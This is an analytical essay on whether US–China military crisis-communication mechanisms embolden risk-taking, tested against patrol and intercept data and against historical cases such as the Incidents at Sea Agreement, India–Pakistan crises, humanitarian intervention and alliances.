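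Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten military encounters and ten coastguard incidents a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to war, for a total risk of about 2 per cent. A new rule halves the danger of the military encounters, which lowers the total to 1.5 per cent. If coastguard incidents then rise from ten to fifteen, the total returns to 2 per cent. Any rise of more than 50 per cent in coastguard incidents therefore makes war more likely than it was before the rule. In the small model, by contrast, a mechanism that halved the danger of every operation did harm only if operations more than doubled. The example leaves out the possibility that a hotline could also help Washington and Beijing contain a coastguard incident that threatened to draw them in.

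### Can both arguments be true?

The Chinese and American arguments about the effects of mechanisms are compatible. A hotline could embolden neither government, or it could make Washington more willing to patrol near China and Beijing more willing to pressure Manila, in which case the two risks would add up.

The two accounts of what Beijing wants conflict. If Beijing mainly feared emboldening the United States, it should refuse dependable lines and precise rules with the US military above all. Stokes and Cooper claim that Beijing has prioritised mechanisms only with the US military, and they would expect it to refuse those that cover the coastguard and the militia or involve weaker neighbours. Events in 2026 fit their account better. Xinhua reported in September that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, and China's defence ministry said in November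 that it valued strategic communication with the US military, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). A vaguely worded memorandum would fit either account, though, since Beijing could take credit for signing it without making American patrols much safer.

By the same test, a US government that feared emboldening Beijing should refuse new military hotlines until China accepted rules for its coastguard or agreements with its neighbours. Washington has instead asked for such hotlines for three decades, so the argument seems to have had little influence on American policy. The administration's hesitation over the memorandum in November 2026 might be an exception, but officials could have had many other reasons for it.

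The two accusations also differ somewhat. Beijing complains that Washington wants safety for operations that China dislikes. Stokes and Cooper complain that Beijing wants safety in its dealings with the US military while keeping its dealings with everyone weaker dangerous. If both are right, we would expect Washington to accept almost any rule that protects its patrols but refuse limits on their number, and Beijing to accept rules only where it cannot count on controlling the outcome.

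### Choosing mechanisms that restrain

Stokes and Cooper do not want to cut off existing channels, and they say Washington should answer if Beijing calls in a crisis. They propose that new mechanisms should restrain Beijing's risky behaviour rather than embolden it, but they do not say in detail how to tell which a mechanism would do. Rules against ramming or using water cannon look safer than another telephone line because they restrict dangerous acts directly.

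Extending such rules to the coastguard and militia would cover much of the gray zone. Whether it would change behaviour depends on why Chinese crews act aggressively. Stokes and Cooper mention a long-running debate over whether these crews lack discipline or are carrying out a deliberate strategy that their leaders can deny. The Quincy Institute manual notes that Chinese units have sometimes acted without authority. If indiscipline is the main problem, Beijing would benefit from rules that helped it control its own crews. If the aggression is deliberate, Beijing will probably refuse the rules, or sign them and blame individual captains for breaking them.

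The most demanding proposal is to bring in China's neighbours. Stokes and Cooper want to make wider multilateral mechanisms a priority, and "maybe even a precondition" for new bilateral ones. If Beijing wants a better line to the Pentagon, Washington could ask it to accept obligations towards Manila first. In USIP's *What Would Effective U.S.-China Crisis Communication Look Like?* (2023), Chad Sbragia, who helped negotiate the Defense Telephone Link, similarly says that effective diplomacy with China may resemble bargaining more than cooperation. This approach gives Washington leverage only when Beijing wants the new mechanism.

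Morris and Marcrum suggest using crisis communication to support deterrence by signalling American resolve, and having US agencies rehearse who would decide what in a crisis. This could address the worry about emboldening Beijing as well as their own. If Washington used the hotline to tell Beijing that the US Navy would escort the next Philippine supply boat, the call would make Beijing more cautious, though it might also make Beijing less willing to answer.

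### The case against conditions

Preconditions are a problem because both governments can set them. Beijing wants to discuss American patrols before it agrees to make encounters safer. If Washington also insists on first addressing the coastguard, the militia and the neighbours, each side will be demanding what the other most wants to withhold, and they may end up with no new mechanism while their forces continue to meet at sea.

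Swaine, writing for the Quincy Institute, argues for going ahead without waiting for such concessions. He proposes a link between US Pacific Command and the PLA's joint staff, staffed 24 hours a day at both ends, and a private channel between one or two trusted people on each side. To get around the dispute over the agenda, he suggests two tiers of talks. Officials in the upper tier would discuss the policies that cause crises, while those in the lower tier would work on controlling crises once they begin. Beijing could raise the issue of American patrols, and Washington could improve the telephone lines without first settling that argument. He also lists steps the United States could take alone, such as adopting crisis guidelines and training a group of advisers.

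Swaine does not really answer the emboldenment argument, because his manual assumes that neither side is deliberately seeking military conflict. Stokes and Cooper assume the same, but they worry about a government that wants to apply pressure without going to war. Some of Swaine's advice could even make that problem worse. He advises leaders to exercise restraint and not to respond to every provocation, and if Washington publicly adopted those guidelines, Beijing might find them more reassuring than any hotline.

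*Avoiding the Abyss* describes a case from the Vietnam War that supports both sides of this dispute. Washington wanted to escalate against North Vietnam, which had strong Chinese support. Through a direct channel, the two governments reached a tacit understanding that China would not send troops if the United States limited its involvement in South Vietnam. Swaine credits this understanding with averting a direct conflict. But it was also an assurance that the other side would not escalate, which is the kind of assurance that worries Stokes and Cooper. By Swaine's account, it did not require China to stop supporting Hanoi.

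Conditions make most sense for assurances like that one, from which Beijing can learn how far it can go. They make much less sense for a line that lets two commanders establish whether a collision was an accident, because such a line reveals little about how Washington would respond to deliberate pressure. Freeman and McFarland suggest looking for channels that neither government is likely to suspend, and point to the regular talks that the Eisenhower administration began with China in the 1950s, which quietly continued until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. Some observers expect that only a near-disaster would persuade the two governments to build anything better, but Swaine thinks one could just as easily lead both to send stronger threats.

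## Military behaviour when channels opened and closed

If crisis-management mechanisms embolden the governments that use them, military operations should become more frequent or more dangerous when a mechanism starts working and less so when it stops. The United States and China have opened, suspended and reopened military channels several times since 2014. Counts of their forces' activity over that period give the moral hazard objection little support, though they are too crude to rule out a modest effect.

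### What a test needs

The Pentagon does not publish a full count of freedom-of-navigation operations, which would otherwise be an obvious measure of risk-taking for a test, because Washington decides when to run them and Beijing objects to them loudly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Strategic Competition in South and East China Seas* (2024), the Pentagon's annual reports list the maritime claims that American forces have challenged around the world but omit the number of challenges to each, to protect the forces involved. The Department of War counted 32 such claims in the year to September 2025. Each could have been challenged once or many times, so that figure is a poor guide to how often American ships sailed near Chinese outposts.

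Most yearly counts therefore come from press reports and from the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), a Beijing think tank directed by Peking University scholar Hu Bo. SCSPI opposes the American operations and has a reason to find as many as it can, so the declines it reports are more believable than the increases. It also counts warships passing through the Taiwan Strait and reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea.

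These counts miss some activity. SCSPI's *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2025) states that an American patrol aircraft flew through the Taiwan Strait on 13 December 2024 without the usual public statement, two days after large Chinese drills ended. If Washington stopped announcing some operations, the published totals could fall while the operations continued.

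The usual measure of Chinese risk-taking is the number of unsafe intercepts, in which a Chinese ship or aircraft comes dangerously close to an American one. Deciding whether an intercept is unsafe is partly subjective. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told International Crisis Group that a fast, close approach might be safe with an experienced pilot but not with a novice. He also said that Americans sometimes call Chinese crews unprofessional for political reasons.

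A test also requires datable changes in the mechanisms. The clearest are the two memoranda of November 2014, the suspension of military talks in August 2022, and their restoration from November 2023.

The hardest problem is reverse causation, because governments often build channels when tension is already high. Freeman and McFarland note that the talks behind the 1998 presidential hotline began after the 1996 Taiwan Strait confrontation. The 2014 memoranda followed a dispute over Washington's indictment of Chinese hackers. If a dispute leads a government both to patrol more and to sign an agreement, the agreement may seem to have emboldened the government. International Crisis Group, however, traces most of the mechanisms to the political momentum of two summits, in 1998 and 2014. Warmer relations at those times could have made the agreements look more calming than they were.

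Suspensions also give biased evidence of whether talks affect military behaviour. Beijing tends to cut off talks when it is angry, and whatever caused the anger may also lead both sides to send more ships. A period without talks could then look dangerous even if the talks had never influenced captains.

### After the 2014 memoranda

On 18 September 2015, Washington and Beijing added rules for encounters in the air to their 2014 memorandum. The next month, an American destroyer sailed close to a Chinese-held reef in the Spratly Islands. Pedrozo and Kraska's table of American operations in the area also begins that month. According to press counts cited by International Crisis Group, freedom-of-navigation operations in the South China Sea rose from one in 2015 to ten in 2020.

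On timing alone, this is the best evidence for the Chinese version of the objection, because Washington obtained rules for safer encounters and then sought more encounters. But these operations usually take a warship within 12 nautical miles of a Chinese outpost, or through waters that China claims around the Paracel Islands. The rules do not cover territorial seas, so an American captain could not count on Beijing to apply them there. If the rules had emboldened Washington, the operations they clearly covered, such as reconnaissance flights well away from the coast, should have grown most. The flight totals that International Crisis Group cites start in 2020, so they cannot show whether this happened.

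China's conduct explains the increase more directly. In these years it was installing missiles and radar and building hangars on its artificial islands. International Crisis Group reports that the Trump administration considered the operational risks of a larger presence small compared with the strategic risks of staying away. Vic Mercado, a former assistant secretary of defence, explained the reasoning: "If we are not operating in their space, we are ceding to their claims". Officials who argued this way had recognised the danger and accepted it. Their reasoning would support the moral hazard objection only if they also believed that the new rules had reduced the danger.

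Some American operations responded to particular Chinese moves. In May 2020 the US Navy sent warships to a standoff between Chinese vessels and a drillship working for Malaysia, and in September 2021 it sent an aircraft carrier near an Indonesian oil rig that was under similar pressure. The number of American operations therefore depends partly on what China does, and it can rise without any change in how much danger Washington will accept.

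Meanwhile, contact between the two militaries fell from 41 visits, communications and other defence exchanges in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year during Donald Trump's first term, according to International Crisis Group. American operations became more frequent as contact declined, the opposite of what would be expected if regular contact made American commanders bolder.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because not every kind of contact declined. High-level calls over the Defense Telephone Link became more frequent between 2017 and 2020. In 2017 the two governments also created a dialogue between their joint staffs, which met once. So American operations increased while exchanges in general declined, but also while the telephone line was used more regularly. The calls matter more to the objection, because a commander is more likely to gain confidence from a working telephone line than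 from a visiting delegation.

The American and Chinese defence ministers had no contact from August 2020 to April 2022. In April 2021 a Chinese defence spokesman complained that activity by American warships around China had risen by more than 20 per cent compared with the same period of 2020, and activity by surveillance aircraft by more than 40 per cent. By Beijing's account, American forces were busier when the ministers were not speaking. But the pandemic may have made activity unusually low in early 2020, and the number of freedom-of-navigation operations halved in 2021. Lower-ranking officials still held two sets of talks that year.

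### The suspension of August 2022

After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks, including meetings on air and sea safety. In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore military contact. The suspension is a better test than most of how these channels affect military behaviour, because its start date depended on a politician's travel plans rather than on the recent number of American patrols.

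The figures below for 2020 and 2021 come mainly from International Crisis Group. Those for 2023 include totals that Global Times (2024) took from SCSPI, and the latest come from SCSPI's *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2026).

| Year | Military talks | Freedom-of-navigation operations, South China Sea | Taiwan Strait transits by warships | Reconnaissance sorties, South China Sea |
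|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No contact between ministers from August | 10 | 13 (SCSPI: 15) | nearly 1,000 |
| 2021 | Lower-level talks only | 5 | 12 | 1,200 |
| 2022 | Suspended from August | at least 2 | 9 | about 1,000 |
| 2023 | Suspended until November | 6 | 6 | about 1,000 |
| 2024 | Restored | 2 | 5 | about 1,000 |
| 2025 | Restored | 2 | 3 | about 1,200 |

If talks emboldened Washington, its operations should have declined during the suspension and recovered afterwards. Taiwan Strait transits fell from nine in 2022 to six in 2023, but they had been falling since 2020 and continued to fall after the talks resumed. Freedom-of-navigation operations fell from six in 2023, when the talks were suspended for most of the year, to two in 2024. The number of reconnaissance flights hardly changed until 2025.

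Other American activity increased in 2024. SCSPI counted 56 bomber sorties in the western Pacific, nearly twice the number in 2023. Surveillance and survey ships spent a combined 706 days in the South China Sea, also well up on the year before, and aircraft carrier groups entered it eight times, up from six. From these three measures alone, one might conclude that the restored talks had made the Pentagon bolder.

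That conclusion does not hold once 2025 is included. With the talks still open that year, SCSPI counted 13 bomber sorties and 197 days at sea for surveillance and survey ships. Only carrier visits kept rising, to nine. Yet the think tank's preface describes "limited growth" in bomber activity and a significant increase in close-in reconnaissance, so its yearly totals are a better guide than its summaries.

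A shortage of available ships explains part of this pattern. According to SCSPI, the Red Sea crisis drew American carriers to the Middle East, and five of the eight carrier visits to the South China Sea in 2024 lasted only three to five days. Faulty welding delayed one carrier's arrival in Japan, and rudder failure held up an amphibious assault ship. The US Government Accountability Office had found half of the navy's 32 amphibious ships in unsatisfactory condition. SCSPI concluded that, except for bombers and surveillance and survey vessels, the United States had reached the limit of how many platforms it could send to the South China Sea and how often. A navy in that position cannot respond to safer patrols by running many more of them, at least until it has repaired its ships.

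Shortages explain the freedom-of-navigation operations less well, since a single destroyer can carry one out on its way elsewhere. The total went from one to ten and back to two, which suggests that political decisions matter a good deal, although Washington says it conducts the operations regardless of current events. In 2024, the first full year after talks resumed, SCSPI, a Chinese think tank that opposes these operations, credited the American military with "greater risk-control awareness" for flying fewer provocative missions close to China. This is the opposite of what the objection predicts, though the talks may not have caused the change.

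SCSPI attributes the rise in reconnaissance flights in 2025 mainly to drones and to air bases in the Philippines. The rise may involve risk compensation, because a drone has no crew and a government may send one where it would hesitate to send a pilot. If so, the safety of drones encouraged the extra flights, rather than the safety provided by a hotline. Drones and nearer bases may also make each flight cheaper, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the lower danger.

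The suspension also leaves part of the objection untested. Beijing cancelled meetings, but the 2014 rules and the Defense Telephone Link stayed in place, though Beijing did not always answer the link. The record of these years is therefore better evidence on whether talks embolden Washington than on whether dependable rules or a dependable hotline would.

### Chinese intercepts

The US Pacific Fleet reported 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with Chinese forces between 2016 and late 2018, according to International Crisis Group. At least three involved fighters intercepting American surveillance aircraft. In September 2018 a Chinese warship came within 41 metres of an American destroyer near Gaven Reef, in the Spratly Islands, before the destroyer turned away. A Pentagon official counted nine "concerning incidents" between aircraft from March to May 2020. In October 2023 the Pentagon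 said it had recorded more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

These figures don't reliably show a trend, because one covers ships as well as aircraft, and "unsafe", "concerning" and "risky" may not mean the same thing. The number of intercepts also depends on how many American aircraft fly in the area. If the number of flights doubled, the number of incidents could double without any change in how Chinese pilots behave. Global Times reports SCSPI's estimate of about 8,000 American military flights a year in the South China Sea. At that rate, there would be about 2,000 flights in three months, and nine incidents in that time would be roughly one for every 220 flights.

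The surge that the Pentagon reported in 2023 most likely happened because Chinese pilots or their commanders had become more aggressive. More flights probably do not explain it, since reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea were no more common in 2022 and 2023 than in 2021.

The surge began in the autumn of 2021, almost a year before the talks were suspended, so the suspension did not start it. It continued during the suspension. In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer crossed 150 yards in front of the USS Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait, and the American ship slowed to 10 knots to avoid a collision. After Biden and Xi met that November, American officials reported fewer risky intercepts.

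This sequence counts against the idea that military channels with Washington embolden Beijing. Chinese intercepts were numerous when contact was poor or absent, and eased when it returned. But the talks may not have restrained anyone. Xi may have wanted a better relationship with Washington in late 2023, and so both agreed to talks and told his air force to be more careful. The dates alone are not enough to distinguish this from a real effect of the talks.

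The intercepts also provide evidence on whether danger restrains the United States, as the Chinese version of the objection assumes. Reconnaissance flights fell from about 1,200 in 2021 to about 1,000 in 2022, when intercepts were common, and returned to 1,200 in 2025, when they were apparently rarer. This is consistent with the intercepts deterring about a sixth of the flights. However, the number of flights did not recover in 2024, after the intercepts had eased, and SCSPI's explanation for 2025 does not involve the behaviour of Chinese pilots. If nearly two hundred risky intercepts discouraged no more than a sixth of the flights, the loss of a few meetings probably would not discourage many more.

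### Chinese pressure on Taiwan and other neighbours

In the American version of the objection, better channels with the US military make Beijing more willing to press weaker opponents. Chinese flights near Taiwan provide a rough test of this claim. Mastro reports in *Encounters and Escalation in the Indo-Pacific* that 1,737 Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone in 2022, more than in the previous three years combined. The zone is an area beyond Taiwan's airspace where it monitors approaching aircraft. Another 1,674 aircraft entered in 2023.

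China kept up near-record pressure on Taiwan through a year in which it had almost no military talks with Washington, so it plainly did not need the reassurance of such talks to do so. This doesn't show that losing the talks increased the pressure, because Pelosi's visit to Taiwan led China both to suspend them and to hold a large round of drills.

The Philippine case is similar. The water-cannon incident of August 2023 happened during the suspension. In March 2024, about four months after Biden and Xi agreed to restore contact, Chinese cutters rammed a Philippine resupply mission and used water cannon on it, injuring four sailors. The first incident could be used to argue that cutting off contact is dangerous, or the second to argue that hotlines give false reassurance. Together they suggest that Beijing's campaign around the outpost had little to do with whether its generals were talking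 to Americans.

Chinese activity near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, shows how easily a mechanism can be wrongly credited or blamed for a change in behaviour. Mastro reports that 188 Chinese vessels entered the islands' territorial waters in 2013, 88 in 2014 and 86 in 2015. Japan and China did not begin operating their mechanism for communication between ships and aircraft until 2018. If they had opened a hotline at the start of 2014, its supporters could have credited it with that year's fall of more than half.

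### The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other throughout the 1960s. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks on its ships. Officers from both navies met each year to review complaints.

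The agreement set no minimum distance between ships and placed no limit on patrols, so either navy could have used the added safety to operate more boldly. Both navies thought it worth keeping, and it became the usual model for later rules of encounter, including those between the United States and China. Dangerous incidents became less common, but relations were also generally improving when the agreement was signed, which could have reduced incidents anyway. The same problem applies to the US–China thaw of November 2023.

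American behaviour became bolder in the early 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's navy held large exercises close to Soviet bases in the North Pacific and the Norwegian Sea. Reagan had come to office promising a much larger fleet and a harder line towards Moscow, and his navy planned to threaten Soviet bases early in any war. These reasons are enough to explain the exercises without the agreement. A critic of the agreement might argue that a decade of safer encounters had made such exercises seem acceptable, but an effect that took about ten years to appear would be very hard to attribute to it.

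The best-known collisions while the agreement was in force happened in February 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped the USS Yorktown and the USS Caron in the Black Sea. The American ships were sailing through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of innocent passage, which international law gives to ships that do not threaten the coastal state as they pass. The same two ships had made a similar passage in 1986 without being hit.

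The agreement dealt mainly with conduct on the high seas, so it gave the least protection where the Americans had chosen to sail. They took a risk to make a legal point, as they did in the later passages near Chinese outposts. Their decision is hard to explain as a response to the safety the rules provided. In 1989 Washington and Moscow settled the legal question by publishing a joint interpretation of innocent passage. This removed a cause of the encounters, which is what Beijing says it wants from talks with Washington, but it also upheld the right that the American ships had been asserting.

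### Testimony and exercises

Officials who have used hotlines often praise them. Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times, according to Freeman and McFarland, and the defence secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. Such testimony is good evidence that a hotline can help once a crisis has begun. It is little help in judging the moral hazard objection, because a list of calls cannot show how many of those crises leaders would have avoided without a hotline.

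Crisis exercises have a similar limitation. In one that International Crisis Group describes, retired officials and scholars from the United States and China played through an accidental collision that left an American warship aground in the Paracel Islands. The Chinese team treated the site as sovereign Chinese waters and was in a position to deny the Americans access, while the American team regarded it as high seas where the US Navy was free to go and help. Both teams sent ships and aircraft with opposing orders before they found a compromise. The exercise showed how a rescue could turn into a confrontation. But it began with the collision, so it could not show whether a hotline would have made the players more willing to send the warship in the first place.

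An exercise to test whether hotlines encourage risk-taking would have to start months before the crisis. The organisers could let each team decide how many patrols to run and how close to send them, and draw lots to determine which teams had a working hotline. Drawing lots would rule out reverse causation, because tension could not influence which teams got one. Other teams could be given a hotline that they believed worked but that failed when they called, which would measure the harm from false security. The players would know that no one could die, and would probably take more risks than real officials. That would matter less than it seems, because the exercise would compare players with a hotline to players without one.

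### How large an effect the counts could hide

Some of these figures are so small that even a strong effect might not show up in them. Freedom-of-navigation operations dropped from six in 2023 to two in 2024, but that could easily be chance. If each of the eight operations had been equally likely to happen in either year, a split at least that uneven would still occur nearly three times in ten.

An increase would be just as hard to detect. If restored talks had led Washington to double these operations from six to twelve, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide almost a quarter of the time. If a mechanism halves the danger of each operation, the number of operations would have to about double for the objection to hold. Comparing one year's count before a change with one year's count after it therefore can't settle whether the change caused such an increase.

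The reconnaissance flights are much more informative, because there are about a thousand of them a year. Even incomplete statistics would have shown a doubling, and nothing like that followed the restoration of talks. The rise of about a fifth in 2025 is too large to be chance, though it could partly reflect better tracking. If the talks had halved the danger of each flight, for example, a fifth more flights would still have left total risk 40 per cent lower. The record of flights over the South China Sea therefore counts against the strong claim that restoring military talks increased the danger by encouraging Americans to fly more.

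Nobody can estimate the danger of each encounter well. When International Crisis Group published its report, it knew of only one collision between American and Chinese forces, which had happened 21 years earlier, in 2001. If the chance of a collision was 3 per cent a year, the probability of 21 years without one was about 53 per cent. If the chance was 6 per cent a year, the probability was still about 27 per cent. The absence of collisions could therefore have occurred whether the rules halved the danger or did nothing.

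Near misses are common enough to give a better estimate, but only if someone records them consistently. The two militaries already review encounters in their talks on maritime safety. If they agreed on what counts as a near miss and also recorded uneventful encounters, they could calculate how often encounters turn dangerous and whether that rate changes when the rules change. Each side would have to accept a definition that sometimes counted against its own crews, and neither has shown much interest in doing so.

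## Evidence from mediation, alliances and intervention

Military records are too crude to show a modest effect of hotlines on risk-taking. Researchers have more evidence from cases where an outsider may rescue one of the parties by brokering a ceasefire, sending troops or honouring an alliance. These cases resemble insurance more than a hotline between rivals does, because the outsider can take on part of the loss.

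If the prospect of rescue makes governments only slightly bolder, a hotline to the enemy should embolden them even less. Evidence of a strong effect would not necessarily apply to hotlines, though, because the effect might depend on something only a rescuer can provide, such as an air force.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their directors-general of military operations since 1971, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* (2018), Moeed Yusuf, who later became Pakistan's national security adviser, describes their crises since then as three-sided bargaining. The United States, fearing escalation, intervenes largely unasked and uses rewards and threats to make both sides step back. It does so whatever its broader foreign policy goals, according to South Asian Voices' *Brokering Peace in Nuclear South Asia*. India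 and Pakistan alternate between raising the risk of war and deferring to Washington to win its support.

Yusuf lists a "moral hazard problem" among the resulting dangers, because a government that expects Washington to stop a war in time has less reason to avoid starting one. But a broker can also restrain both sides. South Asian Voices' *Maintaining Nuclear Peace through Third Parties* traces Yusuf's framework to Timothy Crawford's work on "pivotal deterrence", in which a powerful outsider dissuades two rivals from attacking each other. This is easiest when each rival fears that the outsider will side with the other.

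The Kargil War of 1999 shows both effects. Over the preceding winter, Pakistani soldiers secretly crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near the Indian town of Kargil. Their commanders seem to have expected that fear of nuclear war would lead outside powers to halt the fighting before India could retake the ground. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington that July to meet Bill Clinton. He got a way out of the war, but he had to agree to withdraw from the heights, and Clinton offered nothing of substance on Kashmir.

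At the Lahore summit in February 1999, the Indian and Pakistani foreign secretaries signed a memorandum on confidence-building measures, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests. The memorandum did not prevent the Kargil war, but it cannot have prompted Pakistan's operation, which was already under way.

Yusuf's account can be tested against two crises that happened after his book came out. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and a militant group based in Pakistan claimed responsibility. India bombed a site near Balakot, well inside Pakistan. Pakistan retaliated, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, whom it released two days later. American officials were in contact with both governments, but before the Indian strike John Bolton, the US national security adviser, publicly supported India's right to self-defence. India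 may therefore have counted on American sympathy as much as on an American rescue.

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir on 7 May, and four days of fighting with aircraft, missiles and drones followed. On 10 May Pakistan's director-general of military operations called his Indian counterpart on their hotline, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. Donald Trump announced the ceasefire and credited American mediation. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two militaries had settled the matter directly. These accounts are partly compatible, since Washington may have persuaded the governments to stop while the hotline let their officers arrange it.

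India's retaliation became bolder between 1999 and 2025. In 1999 India kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control, in 2019 it bombed Pakistan itself, and in 2025 it hit several sites at once. The hotline existed throughout, so its presence alone cannot explain the change. American intervention did not look more certain in 2025 either. On 8 May Vice-President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", and the fighting intensified over the next two days. Public anger at the attacks and India's better missiles and drones are more obvious explanations. Both governments may also have become more confident with each crisis they survived, like Schelling's Russian roulette player.

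### Rebels who expect a rescue

Kuperman's *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) makes the best-documented case that the prospect of rescue can cause violence. Kuperman argues that mass killing of civilians is usually a state's retaliation against a group whose members have taken up arms. Rebellion by a weak group is therefore close to suicidal, and it is rare; in 1995 only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic groups were engaged in serious violent rebellion. But leaders who expect foreign help may rebel anyway, and some may provoke a massacre to attract it, which Kuperman likens to insurance fraud.

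Kuperman tested this on Bosnia and Kosovo, relying heavily on interviews with at least a dozen leaders from each. In early 1992 Bosnia's Muslim leaders twice accepted, and twice abandoned, a European plan to divide the republic into ethnic cantons before it left Yugoslavia. They expected that seceding without such a deal would lead to a Serb attack they could not defeat. Almost all the officials he interviewed had believed that international recognition would bring protection. They had expected several thousand deaths, but about 100,000 people died. The 1995 settlement divided Bosnia along broadly similar lines to the plan they had rejected.

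Kosovo's Albanians suffered much worse discrimination than Bosnia's Muslims but avoided armed rebellion for most of the 1990s. The Kosovo Liberation Army began a sustained campaign against the Serbian police in late 1997. One of its founders, Emrush Xhemajli, told Kuperman that the attacks had no military value and were meant to make the enemy "more vicious". NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. Serbian forces killed about ten thousand people and expelled some 850,000 before they left the province.

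In these interviews, people who took a risk explain that they were counting on a rescue. Neither Chinese nor American critics of hotlines have produced evidence of this kind. The evidence has weaknesses. The interviews took place years later, and the Kosovan commanders had won, which may have made their plan seem clearer in hindsight. Most of the Bosnian leaders said they would have seceded even if they had known the consequences, though only after arming themselves better. Much of the harm in Bosnia also came from false security, since its leaders expected faster and stronger intervention than they got.

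*Gambling on Humanitarian Intervention* (Crawford and Kuperman, 2006) includes chapters by sceptics who offer other explanations for the violence. One contributor, Robert Rauchhaus, called his chapter "Conflict Management and the Misapplication of Moral Hazard Theory". Kosovo fits the theory poorly in one respect, because the rebels' conduct was not hidden. NATO's own council described them in its minutes as "the main initiator of the violence". NATO knew what the rebels were doing but could not credibly promise to stand aside while civilians died. Another contributor, Jon Western, disputes the claim that victims usually provoke mass killing. Kuperman himself concedes that popular support for guerrillas could be linked to mass killing because atrocities drive people to support them.

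Two cases that ended in rebellion cannot show how often the hope of rescue causes rebellion. The worldwide trend provides a rough check. Kuperman counts 20 states to which outsiders sent troops to protect civilians after 1990, yet the number of civil wars under way fell for about a decade after peaking in the early 1990s. The end of superpower funding for rebels and governments may have hidden cases in which the hope of rescue encouraged rebels, but a large effect across many countries is hard to reconcile with that fall.

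Kuperman also argues that the prospect of outside help encouraged rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, who took up arms in 2003 and mostly rejected a peace agreement in 2006. Libya is less relevant because the uprising began before NATO intervened in 2011. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013) estimates that the intervention made the conflict last about six times as long, but this is evidence about how intervention affects an existing war, not about whether the prospect of intervention starts one.

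### Promises to allies

Alliances offer more cases to count. Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, examined pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, from 1816 to 2000. They counted each state in a pair as a possible aggressor once per year, which gave 188,326 observations. In 2,199 of these, that state started a militarised dispute by threatening, displaying or using force.

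They distinguished conditional promises, which apply only if an outsider attacks the ally, from unconditional ones, which also allow the ally to strike first in the name of deterrence. They expected unconditional promises to embolden mainly "revisionist" states, which had publicly demanded a change in territory, policy or regime. Such states started a dispute in 109 of 159 observations (69 per cent) with an unconditional promise, compared with 1,505 of 3,067 (49 per cent) without one. Among states without such demands, disputes were very rare either way, and slightly rarer with the promise.

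Benson and colleagues then controlled for factors such as relative power and shared interests. Their marginal effects suggest that an unconditional promise raises a revisionist state's chance of starting a dispute by only about 0.4 of a percentage point. That figure understates the effect because it is calculated for an average pair of states, whose chance of a dispute is about 0.3 per cent. The underlying coefficients imply that the promise raises the state's odds of starting a dispute by almost 90 per cent, which would turn a chance of one in three into nearly one in two. A conditional promise raises the odds by only about 14 per cent.

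Reverse causation could account for part of this difference, since governments may be more willing to make an unconditional promise when an ally already faces an imminent conflict. The measure of revisionism comes from a database of disputes, so it may miss states whose demands never led to one. The results may therefore be better evidence of which side moved first than of whether a dispute would have happened at all.

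*Unpacking Alliances* (Benson 2011) reports a much larger effect. States that had been promised unconditional support for forcing a change on an adversary were 249 per cent more likely to start a dispute, with the yearly chance rising from 0.6 to 2.2 per cent. But states that sign such a pact may already intend to attack, so the figure is weak evidence of moral hazard. Benson also found that conditional defensive promises made an attack on the state that received them 18 per cent less likely. For a minor power with a major-power ally, the chance of a violent attack fell by 39 per cent.

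Moral hazard in an alliance may also help prevent war. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue that a country with a strong backer is more willing to fight back, which can deter an aggressor from starting a crisis.

American experience suggests that a careful patron can limit the danger. The political scientist Michael Beckley examined all 188 militarised disputes in which the United States took part between 1948 and 2010, according to H-Diplo/ISSF. He found evidence that an ally had drawn the country into only five conflicts, which accounted for 18 of the disputes. In War on the Rocks, he identified them as the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, he argued, Washington had other reasons to act or limited its support, or its allies held it back. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*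 adds that scholars have found no war in which the United States fought for a partner emboldened by a US commitment.

These counts measure how often the United States was drawn into conflicts, not how boldly its allies behaved. An ally could take more risks without appearing among the five conflicts if it got away with them or ended up fighting alone. According to RAND, the United States has also tried to prevent the problem by using conditional terms for allies that it thought might drag it into a war. Its 1954 treaty with Taiwan, for example, committed each side only to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which left the United States room to stay out.

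### When the mediator leaves

Unlike allies, mediators usually have no obligation to fight, but their help can still do harm. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, tested this on international crises from 1918 to 2001. Mediation helps the parties settle in the short term, but the agreement can be less durable than one they would have reached alone. A mediator's threats and rewards make a deal attractive while they last. Once the mediator loses influence and the parties' demands change, one party may prefer to fight.

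That is a different problem from moral hazard, because it can arise even if nobody started the crisis in the hope of mediation. Mediators may also take on the hardest disputes, which would be more likely to flare up again even without mediation.

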